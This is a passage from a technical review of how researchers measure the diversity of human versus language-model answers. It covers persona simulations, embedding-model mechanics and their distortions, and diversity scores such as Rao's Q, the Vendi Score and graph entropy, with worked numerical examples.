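Dong and Yakura then tested whether models could reproduce this variety. They created a persona from each writer's age, gender, ethnicity, native language, education, income, social standing, politics and experience with AI. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b each completed the four tasks as every persona, writing in English at a temperature of 1.0.

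All three simulated pools were less diverse than every human pool, including those of people who had received metaphors from AI. Claude's pool came closest, with a centroid similarity of about 0.56, and GPT-4o mini's was furthest, at 0.698. Dong and Yakura report that Claude's pool had 75.3% of the diversity of the pool from people working alone. They appear to measure diversity here as 1 minus the centroid similarity, which is about 0.44 for Claude and 0.59 for the people. The percentage does not mean that Claude produced three-quarters of the people's ideas.

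Next, they had the personas of writers who had worked with AI in their native language do the same and then translate their answers into English. This reduced similarity to 0.528 for Claude and 0.606 for GPT-4o mini. By the same calculation, Claude's pool now had about 80% of the human diversity, but it was still less varied than any of the human pools.

Finally, they varied the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 for GPT-4o mini and Qwen. Claude's temperature could not be set above 1.0. Similarity fell as temperature rose but levelled off at around 0.50, which was 0.04 higher than in the least diverse human pool. Only GPT-4o mini at 2.0 fell below this level, because it produced gibberish. About one word in seven was not a real word, and more than a quarter of the answers did not follow the required format.

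Dong and Yakura did not register the simulations in advance, but they chose settings meant to favour the models, which makes the consistent shortfall more convincing. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives similar evidence from simulations based on much more information about real individuals. The simulated answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers the model gave without any personal information than to the answers of the people it was imitating.

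Other kinds of persona might work better. Yao found that a single sentence stating an occupation produced most of the gain in diversity from personas. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently help, and it reduced diversity on three of the seven models. The personas that Dong and Yakura used had many demographic details but no occupation. Deng and colleagues, who counted categories of ideas instead of comparing embeddings, found that randomly chosen personas, such as a retired politician or an ink chemist, made GPT-4o's ideas as diverse as people's. Their experiment and Dong and Yakura's used different tasks, measures and personas, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrary results.

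A test of whether simulated people can replace real ones needs personas that describe those real people. A company that only wants varied product ideas can choose whichever personas produce the most variety, but that variety would not show that the model had reproduced the differences within any actual population.

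## Turning responses into similarity scores

Many comparisons between people and models rely on embeddings. An embedding model gives similar vectors to the kinds of text it was trained to group together, which may not express the same idea.

### How an embedding model learns what is similar

An embedding model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. A neural network then adjusts each vector according to the surrounding tokens, so that "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "savings". The model then turns the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text, a step called pooling. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), the paper behind the Sentence Transformers library, averages the token vectors by default. Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding models instead add a marker to the end of the text and use the marker's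 vector (Zhang, Li et al., *Qwen3 Embedding*, 2025). In these models a token's vector depends only on the tokens before it, so only the marker's vector can reflect the whole text.

Pooling alone does not produce useful similarities. Reimers and Gurevych averaged the token vectors of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and compared the cosines between paired sentences with human similarity ratings. The rank correlation averaged 0.55 over seven datasets, below the 0.61 from averaging older word vectors that ignore context. After they trained BERT further on about a million labelled sentence pairs, the correlation rose to 0.75.

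Many current models learn from pairs of texts that belong together. According to Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, a description of that model on a site that hosts AI models, its developers took a batch of such pairs and computed the cosine similarity of every possible pairing. They then adjusted the model to pick out the true partners. For a text *q*ᵢ with true partner *d*ᵢ, a simple form of the quantity that training reduces is

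$$L_i = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(q_i,d_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(q_i,d_j)/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over all candidate partners in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. If τ is 0.1, the true partner has a similarity of 0.6, and two wrong partners have 0.2 and 0.1, the fraction is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. If the first wrong partner had a similarity of 0.5 instead, the fraction would fall to 0.73 and the loss would rise to 0.32. Training lowers the loss, so it raises the similarity of true partners relative to wrong ones.

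This favours shared topic because true partners usually share a topic but often differ in meaning. The developers trained all-MiniLM-L6-v2 on more than a billion pairs, including Reddit comments, duplicate questions, and questions with their answers, which share a topic but do not mean the same thing. Most of the wrong partners in a batch are about something else, so recognising the topic is often enough to find the right one. Reimers and Gurevych trained one model to place sentences from the same section of a Wikipedia article closer together than sentences from different sections. The model had to place "Arnold joined the BBC Radio Drama Company in 1988" near "Arnold gained media attention in May 2012", although they report different events.

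Two uses for a brick also share a topic, so a model with this training may give them similar vectors even if the ideas differ. Zhang and colleagues included deliberately difficult wrong partners in their training, which should encourage finer distinctions. But cosine similarity remains weak when two texts share most of their words. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 models, some of them embedding models and others ordinary language models. Among the ten whose vectors were best spread out, the correlation between cosine similarity and correct yes-or-no labels averaged 0.59 for pairs of questions from Quora but only 0.24 for PAWS, a set of sentence pairs made by rearranging words, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog".

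### Choosing an embedding model

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is popular partly because it is small, with only 22 million parameters. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* describes it as five times faster than all-mpnet-base-v2, which gives better results. By default it ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces, and its developers trained it on texts of at most 128 tokens. It suits short responses, such as uses for a brick, but would miss the end of a 350-word story.

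Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which researchers access through the company's servers. When Schaeffer and colleagues embedded some of the same responses again with this model, similarities for individual pairs shifted by up to about 0.016. Saving the original vectors avoids this problem. Researchers can download Qwen3-Embedding in sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and it accepts texts of up to about 32,000 tokens.

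Qwen3-Embedding also accepts a written instruction describing the task, which can change the vectors considerably. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with instructions for different tasks and measured how evenly the vectors filled the available space, on a scale from 0 to 1. For gte-Qwen2, from the series that preceded Qwen3-Embedding, the score was 0.078 with instructions for judging sentence similarity and 0.006 with instructions for sorting texts into clusters. A study should therefore report its instruction and use the same one for human and AI responses.

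A newer or larger model is not always a better choice. Su and colleagues based their main conclusions about diversity measures on MiniLM because developers optimised Qwen3-Embedding and another model, E5, for finding and ranking documents. Ranking the right document first does not require the distances between documents to reflect differences in meaning.

Scores from different embedding models also can't be compared directly. For one set of model-written metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 with text-embedding-3-small and 0.831 with Google's EmbeddingGemma. The metaphors were the same, so the higher score doesn't mean they were less varied. A researcher can instead check whether several embedding models agree on which group is more diverse. Jo and Raghavan chose seven models in advance for this purpose, including some meant to capture style (*Incentives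 Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, 2026).

### Crowded vectors and dominant dimensions

One reason for the different scales is that some models' vectors all point in roughly the same direction. In 2019, as Parupudi recounts, Kawin Ethayarajh found that the vectors of BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. In 2021, William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel described a related problem, in which a few vector entries, or dimensions, have such large values that they dominate the cosine and hide information in the others. They found that putting all dimensions on a common scale made cosine similarity agree better with human judgements.

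Parupudi tested for both faults in 2026. Some of the results are below.

| Model | Average similarity of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.3% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |

All of these except GPT-2 are embedding models. A similarity of 0.75 is barely above what unrelated texts score in E5-large, but it is very high in all-MiniLM-L6.

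E5-large's vectors share a common direction, but no single dimension dominates. Among the ten models without a dominant dimension, the best alternative to cosine improved the correlation with correct labels by only 0.001 on average. A common direction therefore need not spoil the ranking of pairs, but it does compress the differences between their similarity scores. As a simplified example, suppose a common part makes up 0.696 of each vector's squared length. If the remaining parts have a cosine of *c*, the full similarity is 0.696 + 0.304*c*. A gap of 0.279 in *c*, the size of the gap between people and models in Wenger and Kenett's main Alternative Uses comparison, would shrink to 0.085.

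Researchers can remove a common direction by subtracting an average vector, but they should compute that average from a separate collection of texts. If they subtract the response pool's own average and the resulting *n* vectors have equal lengths, the mean similarity between different responders will be −1/(*n* − 1) whatever the responders wrote, so all pools of the same size will appear equally diverse.

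Dominant dimensions distort the ranking of pairs more. For the nine models that had them, comparing the rank order of the vectors' entries instead of their values raised the correlation by 0.053. Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised the average correlation for cosine similarity from 0.324 to 0.417 for these models, but lowered it by 0.014 for the other ten, whose main directions carried useful information. Researchers should therefore check for dominant dimensions before correcting for them.

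Most of the affected models were language models that had not been trained for similarity, but E5-Mistral had such training and still showed the fault. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) examined word vectors from Llama models. To reduce crowding when building an embedding model from a language model, it suggests letting each token draw on the text both before and after it, combined with contrastive training that needs no labelled pairs.

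Parupudi did not test text-embedding-3-small or Qwen3-Embedding. Schaeffer and colleagues used text-embedding-3-small and found a median similarity of only about 0.11 between answers to different prompts, so the model's vectors do not seem to lie in a narrow cone. The evidence for Qwen3-Embedding is less direct because Tsukagoshi and Sasano tested only its predecessor.

A third criticism concerns how developers train the vectors. In 2024, Harald Steck, Chaitanya Ekanadham and Nathan Kallus showed that cosine similarity can be arbitrary for some linear models. For example, a film recommender might predict a viewer's interest by multiplying the matching entries of the viewer's and the film's vectors and adding the results. Two films with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If the developer triples the first entry for every film and divides it by three for every viewer,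 all the predictions stay the same, but the two films' vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

Parupudi cites this result but does not test it on current models. The recommender example does not directly apply to all-MiniLM-L6-v2 or Qwen3-Embedding. Their developers used cosine similarity in training, so rescaling a dimension would change the training loss. The models' scores still depend on which training pairs the developers chose.

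### Embedding a list, an idea or part of an answer

Researchers must also decide how much of an answer to turn into one vector. Wenger and Kenett embedded each responder's whole list of uses. Embedding a whole list makes the distances depend on how many ideas the list contains, as a simplified model shows.

Suppose the vector for each idea is the sum of a topic part **t**, which is the same for every idea, and a part **u** that is independent for each idea. Let each part have a squared length of 1, and let the different parts be at right angles to one another. If a list's vector is the average of its *k* idea vectors, it contains the whole topic part plus the average of *k* independent parts. That average has a squared length of 1/*k*, because the independent parts point in different directions and partly cancel out. The list's vector therefore has a squared length of 1 + 1/*k*. Two lists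 have only the topic part in common, so their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1/k}\,\sqrt{1+1/k}}=\frac{1}{1+1/k}$$

| Ideas per list | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The ideas come from the same distribution in every row, but the distance falls by more than four-fifths. If people listed five ideas and models listed ten, the models' lists would appear about half as far apart as the people's, even if their ideas were equally varied.

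Long lists also make real differences look smaller. Suppose the independent parts of the models' ideas have half the squared length of those in people's ideas. With one idea each, the average distance is 0.50 for people and 0.33 for models, a gap of 0.17. With ten ideas each, the distances are 0.09 and 0.05, and the gap is 0.04.

Real embedding models process a list as one text instead of averaging separate ideas, so these values are not predictions. The human lists in Wenger and Kenett's study had an average similarity of only 0.262, which suggests that the topic part was much smaller than the independent parts or that averaging is a poor approximation. But in the simplified model, longer lists look more alike whatever the sizes of the parts. If the independent part has *r* times the squared length of the topic part, the similarity is 1/(1 + *r*/*k*), which rises with the number of ideas,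 *k*. The same effect may have contributed to the larger distances in Wenger and Kenett's one-word comparison. Researchers can avoid the problem by taking the same number of ideas from each responder before embedding them.

Averaging can also make whole models look alike. *ConSCompF* (2025), a method for comparing language models, combines each model's answers to a prompt into one vector before computing the similarity between models, so two models could score close to 1 even if their individual answers rarely match. However, the method separately scores how much each model's own answers vary.

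Embedding single ideas avoids the effect of list length, but a short idea may be unclear without its context. "Weight" might mean a paperweight or a dumbbell. A researcher could expand every answer into a sentence such as "Use the brick as a paperweight", but the repeated words would make all the answers more similar. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), adding the same seven words of field labels, such as "Vendor name" and "Price", to every document raised similarities both within and between categories.

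Some answers also contain an explanation. Dong and Yakura asked for metaphors with reasons but embedded only the metaphors. One person might compare a boring class to a traffic jam and another to watching paint dry, both because time passes slowly. Embedding the reasons too would probably make these two answers look more similar. It could also make two answers with the same metaphor look less similar if their reasons differ. Leaving the reasons out is appropriate if the study is about the metaphors themselves, but not if it is about how people interpret the experience.

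### Alternatives to embeddings

Other methods compare the words or sentences directly, or use a model that reads both answers at once. The computation these methods need grows at different rates with the number of answers, *n*.

| Method | Work required | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with cosine similarity | One model run per answer | Different ideas about one topic score as similar |
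| Word overlap | Fast text comparisons, with no neural network | Misses paraphrases and counts shared phrasing as similarity |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | One model run per sentence, then fast vector comparisons | Longer answers find close matches more easily |
| Entailment model | One or two model runs for each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs | Gives few degrees of similarity and suits fragments poorly |
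| Language model as judge | One request for each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs | Scores depend on the judge and the wording of the request |

BLEU, a common measure of word overlap, calculates the share of one text's words that also occur in another, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty if the first text is shorter. For "using it as a doorstop" and "using it as a hammer", the shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and the score is 0.67. "Grind the brick up to make dye" and "a red pigment, from the dust" share only the word "the", so they score 0. BLEU therefore rates two different ideas as more similar than two versions of the same idea. Self-BLEU compares each answer in a pool with the others and averages the scores, so a high value means low diversity.

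Word overlap and embeddings can disagree about the same texts. In one of Jo and Raghavan's experiments, 200 people wrote short stories, half of them with GPT-5 mini. The AI's first drafts shared much more wording with one another than the finished stories did. Word overlap among the finished stories was virtually the same with and without AI, but the embeddings of the AI-assisted stories were still more alike. Jo and Raghavan conclude that people varied the wording more than the underlying narrative and style. The remaining similarity may not be in the ideas, because embeddings reflect style as well as meaning.

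Sentence-by-sentence matching embeds each sentence or idea separately, finds the closest match for each one in the other answer, and averages the similarities, usually in both directions. Two lists of the same ideas in different orders would match perfectly. But an idea is more likely to have a close match in a list of twenty than in a list of five, so this method also needs lists of equal length.

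Items are easier to match when they have something more reliable to compare than wording, such as a date. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, asked models from OpenAI, xAI and Google for 200 dates in world history and matched the events by date. This identified "First successful atomic bomb used in warfare" and "Enola Gay takes off for Hiroshima" as the same event. Two ChatGPT lists shared an average of 18 events in 100, while a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list shared 14. However, the lists ranged from 49 to 850 events, and items such as uses for a brick have nothing like a date to match by.

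An entailment model takes two texts and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers can treat two answers as equivalent if each implies the other, which is a stricter test than whether they share a topic. But creative answers are often fragments that make no claim. "A paperweight" implies "a weight" but not the reverse, so they wouldn't count as equivalent. The model would probably label most pairs of different uses for an object "neutral", however similar the ideas were.

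Processing two texts together in one model can measure their similarity more accurately than comparing separate embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych tested both methods on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where a high similarity rating required the same claim and similar reasoning. When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, a version of BERT that processed both arguments together reached a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for separate embeddings.

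The extra accuracy takes more computing time. Reimers and Gurevych estimated that comparing all 49,995,000 pairs among 10,000 sentences would take about 65 hours with BERT and about five seconds with embeddings. The difference matters less for small pools. At the same speed, BERT could compare the 5,151 pairs of responses from Wenger and Kenett's 102 people to one prompt in about 24 seconds. The 780,625 pairs among Jiang and colleagues' 1,250 metaphors would take about an hour.

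A large language model can also rate how similar two answers are. It can follow instructions to ignore wording, but it needs a separate request for each pair and is much larger than BERT. Schaeffer and colleagues object that using language models to compare language models' answers is circular, because the models prefer text that resembles their own. They also cite evidence that ratings change with the choice of model and the wording of the request. They consider it safer to ask a model to name the idea in each answer, because a reader can check the label against the text. Grouping answers by these labels also means the model reads each answer only once, instead of once for every pair that includes it.

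## Summarising many similarities in one diversity score

Fifty answers to one prompt give 1,225 pairwise similarities, which a researcher has to reduce to a single score to compare groups. Mean pairwise distance is one of many options. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) found more than 40 diversity measures, under more than 60 names, in 167 papers on language technology. The choice matters because two sets of answers can score the same on one measure and very differently on another.

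### Variety, balance and disparity

*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) separates diversity into three components. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (Van Dam, 2019) defines them in terms of categories. For a pool of answers, the categories can be ideas. Variety is then the number of different ideas, balance is how evenly the answers are spread over them, and disparity is how much the ideas differ from one another. An increase in any of the three makes the pool more diverse.

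Two invented pools of ten answers show how these components can offset each other. In pool A, five people suggest using a brick as a doorstop and five suggest using it as a hammer, with identical wording within each group. Identical answers have a cosine similarity of 1, and the two ideas have a similarity of 0.4. In pool B, ten people give ten different ideas, and every pair has a similarity of 2/3. Both pools are perfectly balanced. Pool B has five times the variety, but pool A has more disparity because its two ideas are 0.6 apart, while those in pool B are 0.33 apart.

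Pools A and B have the same mean pairwise distance, 1/3. In pool A, 20 of the 45 pairs are identical and 25 are 0.6 apart, so the mean is 15/45. In pool B, every distance is 1/3. When answers with the same idea are identical, mean pairwise distance is the probability that two responders give different ideas, multiplied by the average distance between those ideas. This is 5/9 × 0.6 for pool A and 1 × 1/3 for pool B.

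The probability depends on both variety and balance. If nine people in pool A said "doorstop" and one said "hammer", the pool would still contain the same two ideas, but the probability would fall from 5/9 to 1/5 and the mean distance from 0.33 to 0.12. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, criticises a closely related score for not making clear how to combine variety and balance, and proposes measuring each of the three components separately on a scale from 0 to 1.

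### Scores based on average distance

Rao's quadratic entropy, often called Rao's Q, is the average distance between two answers drawn at random from a pool when the same answer may be drawn twice:

$$Q = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_{ij} = \frac{n-1}{n}\times\text{mean pairwise distance}$$

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between answers *i* and *j*. The double sum includes each answer's distance to itself, which is 0, so Rao's Q is 0.30 for both pools instead of 0.33. This doesn't affect the comparison when the pools are the same size. But if seven models and 102 people both had a mean pairwise distance of 0.70, Rao's Q would be 0.60 for the models and 0.69 for the people. A researcher comparing pools of unequal size should therefore exclude each answer's distance to itself.

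If every answer's vector is scaled to length 1, Rao's Q with cosine distance also equals 1 minus the squared length of the pool's average vector. That squared length is 0.70 in both pools. Any two pools whose average vectors are equally long have the same Q, however their answers are arranged.

Centroid similarity, which Doshi and Hauser used for their stories, has the same limitation. For answer *i* it is

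$$\cos\Bigl(\mathbf{x}_i,\ \tfrac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{x}_j\Bigr)$$

Centroid similarity is 0.795 for every answer in both pools. This is higher than the average similarity of 0.667 because averaging the other answers cancels some of their differences. In a large pool where every answer has the same average similarity to the rest, centroid similarity is roughly the square root of that average.

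The two scores therefore give different percentages. In Dong and Yakura's study, Claude's simulated writers had 75% of the human diversity by centroid similarity. Squaring the centroid similarities gives approximate average pairwise similarities of 0.31 for the simulated writers and 0.17 for the people, so the figure would be a little over 80% by mean pairwise distance.

Maximising an average distance can also produce a pool that few people would call diverse. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, placed 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average distance is 0.91 with four points on each corner, but only 0.71 with the points spread over the whole square. A group whose answers cluster at a few extremes can therefore score higher than one whose answers cover the whole range.

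### Effective numbers of clusters

Another approach is to sort the answers into clusters of similar meaning and count them, giving less weight to rare ones. If cluster *i* contains a share *p*ᵢ of the answers, the effective number of clusters is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

The sum with its minus sign is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Pool A has an effective number of 2 and pool B has 10. A pool with nine "doorstops" and one "hammer" would have an effective number of 1.38. Ecologists call this score Hill-Shannon diversity. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of factual claims by language models, uses it because it balances the influence of frequent and rare claims.

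The score measures variety and balance but not disparity, so ten kinds of doorstop, each in its own cluster, would count as much as ten unrelated uses. It also depends on the clustering method. When Schaeffer and colleagues clustered model-written metaphors on twelve topics, one method produced 22 to 41 clusters per topic and another produced 6 to 17.

Ecologists can adjust the weight of rare categories through an order *q*:

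$$N_q = \Bigl(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Order 0 counts the categories, the limit as *q* approaches 1 is the effective number above, and higher orders depend increasingly on the most common categories. Results at different orders can move in opposite directions. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own output. After nine rounds, a sample of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer different words, but the chance that two words drawn at random would match had fallen by nearly half because the most common words had become less dominant. Diversity therefore fell at order 0 but rose at order 2. Srivastava recommends reporting several orders. The experiment concerns words, but a pool of answers could similarly lose its rare ideas while the common ones became more evenly shared.

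### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score gives an effective number without sorting answers into clusters. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with the grid of similarities between all *n* answers, including each answer's similarity of 1 to itself, and divide every entry by *n*. They then compute the grid's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which measure how much of the pool lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

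$$\text{Vendi Score} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

Pool A has two eigenvalues above zero, 0.7 and 0.3, and a Vendi Score of 1.84. Pool B has one eigenvalue of 0.7 and nine of 0.033, which give a score of 3.56. In both pools, the 0.7 eigenvalue corresponds to the direction that all the answers share. The remaining 0.3 lies in one direction in pool A but is spread over nine in pool B. The average distance does not capture this difference.

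A Vendi Score of 3.56 means that pool B is as diverse as 3.56 answers with similarities of 0 to one another. It does not mean that the pool contains three or four ideas, because answers to the same prompt are rarely that dissimilar. If an embedding model gave every pair in pool B a similarity of 0.9, the score would be only 1.65, although the ten ideas would be unchanged. Vendi Scores from different embedding models are therefore no more comparable than average similarities are.

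When a pool contains many ideas, the Vendi Score is more sensitive than average distance (Rao's Q) to changes in their number. For *k* equally common and completely dissimilar ideas, Rao's Q is 1 − 1/*k* and the Vendi Score is *k*. Increasing the number of ideas from 10 to 20 therefore doubles the Vendi Score but raises Rao's Q only from 0.90 to 0.95.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) extends the score to other orders by putting the eigenvalues into the formula for *N*<sub>q</sub>. Higher orders give more weight to the largest eigenvalue, so pool B's advantage shrinks and eventually disappears.

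| Order of the Vendi Score | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 (the usual score) | 1.84 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| Infinity | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Some evidence suggests that the usual Vendi Score matches human judgement. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared automatic scores for sets of research proposals with the majority judgement of human annotators. The Vendi Score agreed with the annotators 87% of the time, more often than the other measures tested, including average pairwise distance. Agreement may differ for short creative answers, however.

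The Vendi Score can also fall when items move further apart. In an example by Mironov and Prokhorenkova, moving one of three vectors further from both of the others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. They argue that a reliable measure should rise whenever any distance rises, always penalise duplicates, and not jump when distances change slightly. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three requirements. They constructed two that do, but these are practical to compute only for small pools.

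### Scores that ignore the size of the differences

Effective rank uses the same entropy formula to measure how many directions a pool's variation occupies. Applied directly to the grid of similarities, it is identical to the Vendi Score. But Schaeffer and colleagues first subtract the pool's average vector, then use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, scaled to add to 1. Subtracting the average removes the shared direction, and the scaling removes information about how large the remaining differences are. The centred effective rank is 1 for pool A, whose answers differ along a single line, and 9 for pool B.

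Graph entropy also removes the overall size of the differences. For each answer, it divides the distance to every other answer by the sum of those distances, computes the entropy of the resulting shares, and adds up the entropies:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i} f_{ij}\ln f_{ij},\qquad f_{ij}=\frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_{k} d_{ik}}$$

Each answer in pool A is at zero distance from four others and equally far from the remaining five, so its entropy is ln 5 and the total for all ten answers is 10 ln 5, or 16.1. Each answer in pool B is equally far from all nine others, so the total is 10 ln 9, or 22.0, the highest possible for ten answers.

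A third pool shows the weakness of both scores. Pool C contains ten wordings of a single idea, and every pair has a similarity of 0.967. Its distances are one-tenth of those in pool B but just as uniform.

| Score | Pool A: two distant ideas | Pool B: ten closer ideas | Pool C: one idea in ten wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.033 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.030 |
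| Centroid similarity | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.981 |
| Effective number of clusters | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Vendi Score | 1.84 | 3.56 | 1.22 |
| Effective rank, centred | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Graph entropy | 16.1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

Centred effective rank and graph entropy are as high for the ten paraphrases as for ten different ideas. Real answers that are similar can also score highly. When Schaeffer and colleagues ranked twelve topics by the diversity of each model's metaphors, "time" was the least diverse by Rao's Q but the second most diverse by effective rank. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, but the small differences among them pointed in many directions. A study that reported only effective rank would have missed this repetition.

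### EmbDivBench: testing 21 measures

Su and colleagues built a benchmark, EmbDivBench, to test how well 21 embedding-based measures detect each of Stirling's components. For each component, they made series of five datasets in which only that component increased. To increase variety, they raised the number of categories from 10 to 50. To increase balance, they started with one category holding half the items and ended with all categories holding equal shares. To increase disparity, they kept 50 categories but drew them from more broad groups, going from 10 to 50.

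Every dataset had 10,000 items. In the simulated version, the items were random vectors scattered around chosen centres, so no embedding model could affect the result. In the other version, they were Wikipedia sentences embedded with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and the categories were the articles' topics. Su and colleagues scored each measure by the rank correlation between its ordering of the five datasets and the correct ordering, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

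On the simulated data, six measures had correlations of at least 0.9 on all three components, but none did on the Wikipedia sentences. There, the average correlation for mean pairwise distance fell to about half its value on the simulated data, and several alternatives, including the Vendi Score, did better on every component. Graph entropy did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.88 on the Wikipedia sentences, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance and suggest graph entropy for researchers who are not mainly interested in one component.

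They recommend other measures for particular components. One for variety is Chamfer distance, the average distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour, which is 0 for pool A and 0.33 for pool B. But it would also be 0 for a pool in which fifty ideas each occurred twice, so it suits pools with few exact repeats. Another, for both variety and disparity, is the total length of the shortest network of links that connects all the answers, which is 0.6 for pool A and 3.0 for pool B. Even this measure detected disparity only moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.70 across three embedding models.

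The results also depend on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance did poorly on variety and balance with MiniLM but reasonably well on both with Qwen3-Embedding. Graph entropy's correlation for disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM but only 0.50 with Qwen3-Embedding.

### From 10,000 sentences to fifty answers

EmbDivBench is good evidence that mean pairwise distance can miss differences in variety and balance, as the two-pool example also shows. Its ranking of the alternatives is less certain to hold for fifty answers to one prompt. With 10,000 sentences and at most 50 categories, its categories average at least 200 sentences each, whereas many ideas in a small pool occur only once. Its Wikipedia topics also differ from each other more than uses for a brick do, and its sentences are 100 to 300 characters long, while many creative answers are short fragments.

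Another limitation is that the benchmark tests only whether a measure ranks datasets correctly, not how much its value changes. This favours graph entropy, which often changes little. Suppose fifty answers divide evenly among ideas that all have a similarity of 2/3 to one another. Going from 10 ideas to 50 raises graph entropy by 2%, from 190.3 to 194.6. Mean pairwise distance rises by 9%, and the Vendi Score rises by 88%, from 3.56 to 6.71. A tiny change in graph entropy can be reliable with 10,000 items, but sampling error may easily hide it in a small pool.

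Graph entropy barely changes on real texts either. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for computing these scores, compared about 800 essays by people with essays by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model designed to capture writing style, mean pairwise distance was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the AI essays. Graph entropy was 5,369 for the human essays and 5,320 for the AI essays, a difference of less than 1%. With an embedding model for meaning, the two groups had nearly equal mean distances, 0.825 and 0.824, but differences between essay topics probably account for much of those distances.

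Graph entropy does not change if all the distances in a pool of answers shrink equally. This makes it a poor choice as the only score for comparing people with models, because one of the main concerns is that models' answers are closer together in meaning than people's.

### Within-model, between-model and total diversity

When several models each answer a prompt many times, Schaeffer and colleagues use a method from ecology to divide the diversity of the whole pool into parts. Within-model diversity is the average diversity of each model's own answers, between-model diversity is how much the models' average answers differ, and total diversity is that of all the answers together. If *M* models give equal numbers of answers, Rao's Q divides exactly:

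$$Q_{\text{total}} = Q_{\text{within}} + Q_{\text{between}},\qquad Q_{\text{between}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_m-\bar{\boldsymbol{\mu}}\rVert^2$$

Here **μ**ₘ is the average vector of model *m*'s answers and **μ̄** is the average over all models. Suppose the answers in pool A came from two models, one of which always said "doorstop" and the other "hammer". Within-model diversity would be 0 and between-model diversity would be 0.30. If each of five models had instead given both answers once, within-model diversity would be 0.30 and between-model diversity would be 0. The total is 0.30 in both cases, but in the first, users could get more variety by consulting both models, while in the second, consulting a different model would add nothing.

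Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics. Diversity averaged 0.191 within models and 0.341 in total, so differences between models supplied about 44% of the total. These figures imply an average distance of about 0.20 between two answers from the same model and 0.35 between answers from different models. Some of the difference between those two distances may be in style rather than ideas.

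The diversity of answers from people who each answer once should be compared with within-model diversity if the question is about everyone using one chatbot, and with total diversity if it is about people spread evenly across several chatbots.

Other scores do not split into within-model and between-model parts that add up to the total. In the same data, the average effective rank was 17.4 within models, 6.5 between them and 43.7 in total, because different models' answers varied in partly different directions. Even Rao's Q adds up exactly only if the models' average vectors keep their original lengths. Schaeffer and colleagues rescale these vectors to length 1 in their charts, which raises between-model diversity from about 0.150 to 0.184.

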